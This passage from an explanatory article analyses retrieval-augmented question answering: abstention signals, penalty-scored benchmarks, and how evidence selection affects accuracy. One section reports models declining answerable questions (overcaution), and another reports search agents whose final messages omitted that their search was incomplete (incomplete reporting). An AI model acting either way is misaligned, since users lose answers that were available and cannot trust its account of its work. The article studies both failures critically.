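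Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals. One is the sufficiency verdict, this time from a smaller model. The other is the answering model's own confidence, which they measured in one of two ways:

- For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether its answers were correct. The share of "correct" verdicts is the confidence.
- For models such as Gemini and GPT, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each.

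Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, estimates the risk of error from the two signals, and the system declines to answer when the risk is above a chosen limit. Lowering the limit reduces *coverage*, the share of questions answered, and should raise *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are correct.

Adding the sufficiency verdict to confidence raised selective accuracy by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with confidence alone. On HotPotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma when it answered only the safest questions, and over 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of them. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time overall, the verdict did not raise its selective accuracy.

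Training a model to decline worked less well. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 whose evidence was insufficient. Before training, the model declined 11.8% of test questions and answered 59.4% wrongly. Afterwards, it declined 2.2% and answered 74.8% wrongly. The other 1,600 examples all had answers, which may have trained the model to answer by default.

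### When repeated answers share the same mistake

The two-answer check and many other confidence estimates rely on agreement between samples. This works for a fact like Kalai's birthday, where the guesses differed. Retrieval can make it fail, because every sample depends on what the retriever returns. When the retriever returns the same passages almost every time, five samples show how consistently the model writes from those passages, but not whether other passages would have led to a different answer. Julka calls this *retrieval-state lock-in*. The repeated passages can be wrong, as with the pharaoh Ramesses II, or the search can return nothing each time, so that the model answers from the same false memory.

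This pattern is common, since about half of the errors in Julka's tests stayed the same in all five attempts. Lock-in explains at most that share, because a firmly held false memory or a faulty reference answer would also produce the same error each time.

Julka adds two checks that don't depend on agreement. The first compares the answer with each retrieved passage. If $E$ of $K$ passages support the answer and $C$ contradict it, the risk score is

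$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{E-C}{K}\right)$$

If one of ten passages supports the answer and four contradict it, the score is 0.65, where 0.5 is neutral. The other check tests whether the graph of linked facts contains a path from the question to the answer. The temple question had such a path because the wrong pharaoh was linked to a neighbouring temple, so only the comparison with the passages indicated a problem. Across all the questions, that comparison had almost no correlation (0.03) with agreement between samples, so each can catch errors that the other misses.

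When the system accepted an answer only if all three checks rated it low-risk, 91.9% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 69.7% when it accepted everything. Outside the dataset that Julka used to set the thresholds, the figure was 81.6%. But the rule accepted only 7.7% of answers. It accepted none on a set of yes-or-no questions, because a graph cannot contain a path to "yes".

The scoring formula shows when such caution is worthwhile. For every 100 questions, accepting every answer gives about 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, while the strict rule gives about 7 correct answers and fewer than one wrong.

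| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accept every answer | Accept only if all checks agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 points | 6 points |
| 3 | −21 points | 5 points |

The strict rule does better once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.1 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 68%. A rule that accepted more answers than the strict one might do better than both.

### Refusing questions that have an answer

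A system can also decline too often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 11% of the questions for which it had sufficient evidence. Perhaps more often, a system declines because the retriever missed a fact that was in the collection. Declining is reasonable given what the retriever returned, but the user still doesn't get an answer that was available.

Tests that include unanswerable questions can reward this failure, as Banerjee and colleagues' test on scientific papers did. The made-up results below, for 38 answerable and 12 unanswerable questions, show how.

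| | Better retriever | Worse retriever | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly, of 38 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Unanswerable questions declined, of 12 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 36 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

The first two systems tie, although one finds more answers and the other declines more readily because it finds less. If the test had more unanswerable questions, the worse retriever would score higher. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately would show this difference.

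A penalty for errors does not solve this, since unnecessary and justified refusals both score 0. The usual remedy is to search again before declining, or to report what the system found and what is missing. For the Swift question, "Jonathan Swift wrote it, but I found nothing about where he came from" is more useful than a refusal and safer than answering "Nottinghamshire".

### Current scores when errors cost points

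Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software, and the models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident. If $c$, $w$, $d$ and $h$ are the numbers of correct, wrong, declined and partly correct answers, the score is

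$$100\cdot\frac{c-w}{c+w+d+h}$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, answered 36% of the questions correctly and scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which puts its score at about −10. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. This is partly a weakness of the measure, because such a program is useless, but it also shows how often most models guessed wrong.

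Scores have risen greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model listed, so it scored below Gemini because it gave more wrong answers. The approximate figures below are calculated from the published scores and rates.

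| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly correct | about 37% | about 10% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if the penalty were 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, and Gemini leads at any higher penalty. The last row assumes that neither model would behave differently if the prompt stated a higher penalty, but Fable might decline more often. Because the benchmark allows no search, it measures how well a model judges its own memory. A model that does this well could still fail to decline when given a page that lacks the needed fact.

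## How much harder selection makes the task

Finding facts and writing an answer from them seems harder than writing up supplied facts, for three reasons. Selection adds many ways to go wrong, its errors carry over into the text, and success is harder to check. All three are true, but there is an objection to each that limits how much it proves.

### Premises and objections

The seven triples about *Gulliver's Travels* form 127 different sets, and only one of them consists of exactly the author and Swift's birthplace. The 21 million passages that Lewis and colleagues searched form about 220 trillion pairs. But the number of possible mistakes is a poor guide to how often a system makes them, since a retriever rules out nearly all of them at once. The data-to-text task is also harder in one way, because the system must state every fact it receives, whereas a question permits a short answer.

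Suppose a model writes each fact correctly 99% of the time. It then gets every fact right in $0.99^7$, or 93%, of its seven-fact texts and in 98% of its two-fact answers. Question answering is then harder only if the system selects the right two facts less than about 95% of the time. A search for one famous fact may succeed more often than that. For the news questions in MultiHop-RAG, the top ten chunks contained all the needed facts only 19% of the time.

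Retrieval errors carry over into the answer because a model that uses only the retrieved evidence can't state a fact that the retriever missed. The model may have learned that fact in training, however. Any large model can give Swift's birthplace from memory, but one trained before March 2026 can't name PayPal's current chief executive. An answer from memory also has no retrieved evidence to support it.

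Checking an answer is harder when the system selects the knowledge, because somebody has to establish what is true. A grader of data-to-text generation needs only the triples. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) needed 14 student annotators and more than 400 hours to verify the evidence for the 830 questions of *BrowseComp-Plus*, the collection on which Liu and Zhu tested search agents. Once that work is done, comparing a short answer with the reference is quick. The grader of a data-to-text system still has to look for every fact that the text should state, and the two judge models of Kochelka and colleagues differed three- or fourfold on how often facts were missing. Difficulty in checking makes errors harder to notice and to remove by training, but doesn't cause them directly.

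These premises can support two claims. The first is that a given question is harder to answer when the system must find the evidence than when someone supplies it. This is almost certain for an ideal system, which could ignore any help it didn't need, so only the size of the gap remains to be measured. The second is that question answering as a whole is harder than data-to-text generation. This depends on the questions and fact sets being compared, because naming the capital of France is easier than describing a full box score.

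### Splitting accuracy in two

Let $S$ mean that the system selected all the needed evidence. Its accuracy is then

$$P(\text{correct})=P(S)\,P(\text{correct}\mid S)+P(\text{not }S)\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{not }S)$$

The last term shows how much selection errors affect the answers. It would be zero if a system were always wrong without complete evidence. If the system were right as often without complete evidence as with it, selection would make no difference.

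For MultiHop-RAG, GPT-5 answered 60% of questions correctly from ten chunks and 86% when the needed articles were guaranteed. With 19% as the share of questions for which the chunks were complete, and $x$ for the unknown accuracy without complete evidence,

$$0.60=0.19\times0.86+0.81\,x,\qquad x\approx0.54$$

This mixes two samples. The 19% covers all 2,255 questions, while GPT-5's scores come from 50 of them, for which the chunks were complete 28% of the time. The matching figure gives

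$$0.60=0.28\times0.86+0.72\,x,\qquad x\approx0.50$$

GPT-5 would have answered about 12 of the 14 questions with complete evidence and about 18 of the other 36, rounded to whole questions. The same calculation gives lower figures for the other two models that Banerjee and colleagues tested.

| Model | Needed articles guaranteed | Top ten chunks | Implied accuracy without complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
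| GPT-5 | 86% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 44% | 31% |

The formula is always true, but the 86% used in the calculation comes from a different condition. Using it here assumes that GPT-5 does equally well with ten chunks that contain every needed fact, and that the 14 questions with complete evidence are no easier than the rest. These assumptions have little effect on $x$ here. If GPT-5 had answered all 14 correctly, $x$ would be 0.44, and if it had answered only ten, 0.56. The assumptions matter more with 200 chunks, which were complete for 90% of the questions. In that case, 0.90 × 0.86 is 0.77, which is above GPT-5's score of 0.76, so $x$ would have to be negative, either by chance or because GPT-5 uses fragments less well than full articles.

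GPT-5 is right half the time without complete evidence, possibly because it remembers some of the news. It may also be guessing, since 37 of the 50 questions ask for a comparison or about the order of events, and such questions often have only two possible answers. Some of the annotated evidence may also be unnecessary, if another article reports the same fact or one of two listed facts settles the question. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking the same questions without any chunks would at least show how often memory and guessing together produce the right answer.

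Missing evidence does far more damage when an answer is hard to guess or remember. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions where only some agents found a key document, Liu and Zhu recorded accuracies of 73.8% with it and 2.2% without. ($S$ is looser here, since finding one key document was enough to count.)

However, finding evidence did not guarantee a right answer. Liu and Zhu divided each agent's failures by whether it had found a key document. Five of the six agents had not found one in 52–64% of their failures, while Kimi K2.6 had found one in 52% of its failures. Some agents that failed after finding a key document still lacked other evidence. For example, gpt-oss-120b had missed at least one other key document in 43% of these cases. Even so, better search alone would leave many errors.

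### The same questions with the evidence supplied

BrowseComp-Plus also allows a more direct test, because a researcher can either give the model the documents needed to answer a question or hide them among 100,000 others. To find these documents, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it look for web pages supporting every clue. Annotators then checked that the pages were enough to answer the whole question, and searched for more where they weren't. This produced about six evidence documents per question.

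The table shows the share of correct answers in each condition. Most figures come from the 2026 paper, but Qwen3-32B's score with the evidence supplied comes from the 2025 version of *BrowseComp-Plus*.

| What the model had | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| A search tool using BM25 | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| A search tool using embeddings | 35.4% | 10.4% |
| All the evidence documents | 93.5% | 83.3% |

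With the better search tool, GPT-4.1 got 65% of the questions wrong. When it was given the evidence, it got 6.5% wrong, and annotators confirmed that the documents contained what it needed to answer those questions. The gap between searching and being given the evidence is even larger for Qwen3-32B, which seldom searched more than once. About 6% of its answers failed with the evidence supplied only because the documents were too long for it. Much of GPT-4.1's advantage comes from searching, since the two models are ten points apart when given the evidence, but GPT-4.1 is right more than three times as often when they have to search.

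The question, model and grading stay the same, but the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, whereas the supplied documents were complete. When GPT-4.1 could also open full documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, which still leaves a gap of 50 points. The question writers also deliberately made the questions hard to answer by searching. Most everyday questions would show a much smaller gap, as did the questions about scientific papers that Banerjee and colleagues used.

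Newer agents have also become much better at searching. GPT-5 answered 70.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with the embedding tool. It answered 26.2% from memory, so Chen, Ma and colleagues suspect it may have seen some of the questions in training. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agents' scores, lists 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 on the original BrowseComp in July 2026, with a budget of 10 million tokens. That test uses the live web and includes questions that BrowseComp-Plus leaves out, so the score is not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 93.5%. But it suggests that a strong agent with a large budget can now close most of the gap, even on questions designed to have answers that are hard to find.

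A more controlled experiment in *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) starts from 55 points where an agent had retrieved a document but had not selected a passage of verified evidence in it. The agent continues twice from each point, once with the passage it had selected and once with the missed passage instead. Everything before that point is identical, and the agent can keep searching in both versions.

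| | Agent's own selection | Missed passage supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all 55 cases | 74.5% | 83.6% |
| Success, 30 cases where the agent had missed the evidence completely | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Further searches in those 30 cases | 10.7 | 3.9 |

The nine-point gain over all 55 cases could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 20 points. The 17-point gain in the 30 cases has an interval of 3 to 33 points and amounts to five more successes, all from one of the two groups of tasks that the researchers combined. The fall in further searches is clearer and appears in both groups. An agent that overlooks a passage can often recover, but needs about seven more searches to do so.

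People have trouble with selection too. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a test on document collections, people who received the right documents scored about 18 points higher than the best agents. When people used the same BM25 search tool as Gemini 3 Pro, they did about as well as the model. Misreading caused 64% of the failures specific to people, while those specific to the model came equally often from retrieval and misreading (43% each).

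### Finding every relevant document

Some questions need all the evidence in a collection, such as every medical paper that reports kidney injury as a reaction to a drug. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested current agents on this kind of selection, using collections of up to 291,000 documents. The agents returned only lists of documents, not written answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an $F_1$ of 64.4%. When the agents received just 100 documents to judge, they scored between 92.9% and 94.0%.

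The researchers take the 30-point gap as evidence that searching a collection is much harder than judging documents. But half of the 100 documents were relevant, compared with about 5% of the collections, and that difference alone could produce the gap. Suppose an agent accepts 94% of relevant documents and wrongly accepts 6% of irrelevant ones. With 50 of each, it finds 47 relevant documents and wrongly accepts three, for an $F_1$ of 94%. With 50 relevant documents among 1,000, it still finds 47 but wrongly accepts 57:

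$$F_1=\frac{2\times47}{50+(47+57)}\approx61\%$$

The agent judges each document exactly as well as before, yet its score drops by 33 points.

Recall, the share of relevant documents found, is better evidence because wrongly accepted documents don't affect it. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to all of it, recall fell from 80% to 48% for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and from 84% to 53% for one using GPT-6-Astra. Opus 5.5's recall fell only from 84% to 81%.

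The OpenAI agents lost recall mainly because they read only a small sample of the documents, wrote rules for finding similar text, and ran the rules over the rest. In one search for claims that contradict an accompanying passage, GPT-6.1-Sol never saw 98.9% of the documents. Opus 5.5 divided the same collection among smaller models that read all of it, which raised recall from 18% to 80%. A simple program that had a cheap model read every document did about as well as Opus on average (80.8% and 81.9%), at about a tenth of the cost. Selection thus depends partly on how much of the collection a system reads. Users may not know when a search was incomplete, since the OpenAI agents' final message did not mention this in 184 of 200 runs.

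### When search scores higher than a supplied document

One prominent set of tests seems to suggest the opposite. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* introduced four tests of factual accuracy, three using text and one using images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the text tests work.

| Test | What the model gets | How judge models grade it |
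|---|---|---|
| Grounding | a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, with an instruction to use nothing else | a long response fails if it contains one unsupported claim or doesn't properly address the request |
| Parametric | a short factual question and no tools | they compare a short answer with a reference |
| Search | a question that usually takes several steps, and a web search tool | they compare a short answer with a reference |

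Thirteen of the 15 models scored higher on Search than on Grounding, including Gemini 3 Pro, the leader overall. These are the scores of five models:

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |

The data-science platform Kaggle hosts a live leaderboard for newer models, while the scores here date from the launch.

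Finding facts may be harder, but models score lower when they are given the document, probably mainly because of how responses are graded. In one Search question, the model must find how many solo albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before then, and the whole answer is "Two". A Grounding response may contain dozens of claims, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. If a response makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported, $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, of responses pass. A Grounding score of 69 is therefore compatible with a low error rate per claim.

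The judges may also be too strict on Grounding. Human graders accepted 79% of a sample of 320 responses. Based on the published error rates, the two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, would have accepted 64% and 77% of them, or 70% on average. Correcting for this would narrow the gap for most models but would not close it for Gemini 3 Pro.

Grounding also differs from data-to-text generation because the model has to select facts within the document. One request about a legal text asks only what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded, so the model has to find that court's view and leave out several others. "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" doesn't explain why revenue fell, even though the document supports the statement, because it leaves out the reasons. Large models make few errors when they restate a handful of triples, so a Grounding score of 69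 can't be used to estimate how well they do that task.

The questions also went through different filters. Cheng and colleagues removed Search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and Parametric questions that any of five open-weight models could answer. They told the writers of the Grounding requests to avoid mathematics and expert knowledge. These choices may help explain why the two exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher on Grounding. Filtering with Gemini 2.5 Flash may have left Search questions that are unusually hard for Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the Grounding judges.

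The Parametric scores are relevant to the objection that a model may already know the answer. They range from 15.8 to 76.4, so some models can make up for a failed search from memory much better than others. But the Parametric and Search questions differ, so subtracting a model's Parametric score from its Search score doesn't measure what searching adds.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would keep the facts and the required answer the same and vary only how much of the selection the system has to do. The test could have five versions for the question about who wrote *Gulliver's Travels* and where he was from.

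| Version | What the system gets | What a lower score than in the row above would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | the author and birthplace triples, with an instruction to state both | – |
| Writing an answer | the same two triples and the question | the cost of answering a question instead of stating facts |
| Choosing from a few | all seven triples and the question | the cost of rejecting irrelevant facts |
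| Searching | the question and a large collection containing the two facts | the cost of finding them |
| Memory | the question only | the loss when there is no evidence at all |

ToTTo and FeTaQA already supply much of the material for the middle steps, because they share many reference sentences.

The facts should be invented, or newer than the models' training data, so that models can't answer from memory when a search fails. Kochelka and colleagues made fictional triples that would work for this. Each version should require the same number of facts, so that shorter answers have no advantage, and the same grader should check every text for false, unsupported and missing claims. Documents should appear in the same form whether the system finds them or receives them, unlike in BrowseComp-Plus, where one condition uses excerpts and the other uses full pages. If the score counts wrongly accepted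 documents, the proportion of irrelevant documents should stay constant, or the researchers should report recall separately.

The test would need several hundred questions. With 55 pairs, the interval around a nine-point difference was 22 points wide, and halving that width takes about four times as many pairs. The questions should also vary in how hard they are to search for. Researchers should report each difficulty level separately, because an overall average would depend mostly on how many hard questions they included.
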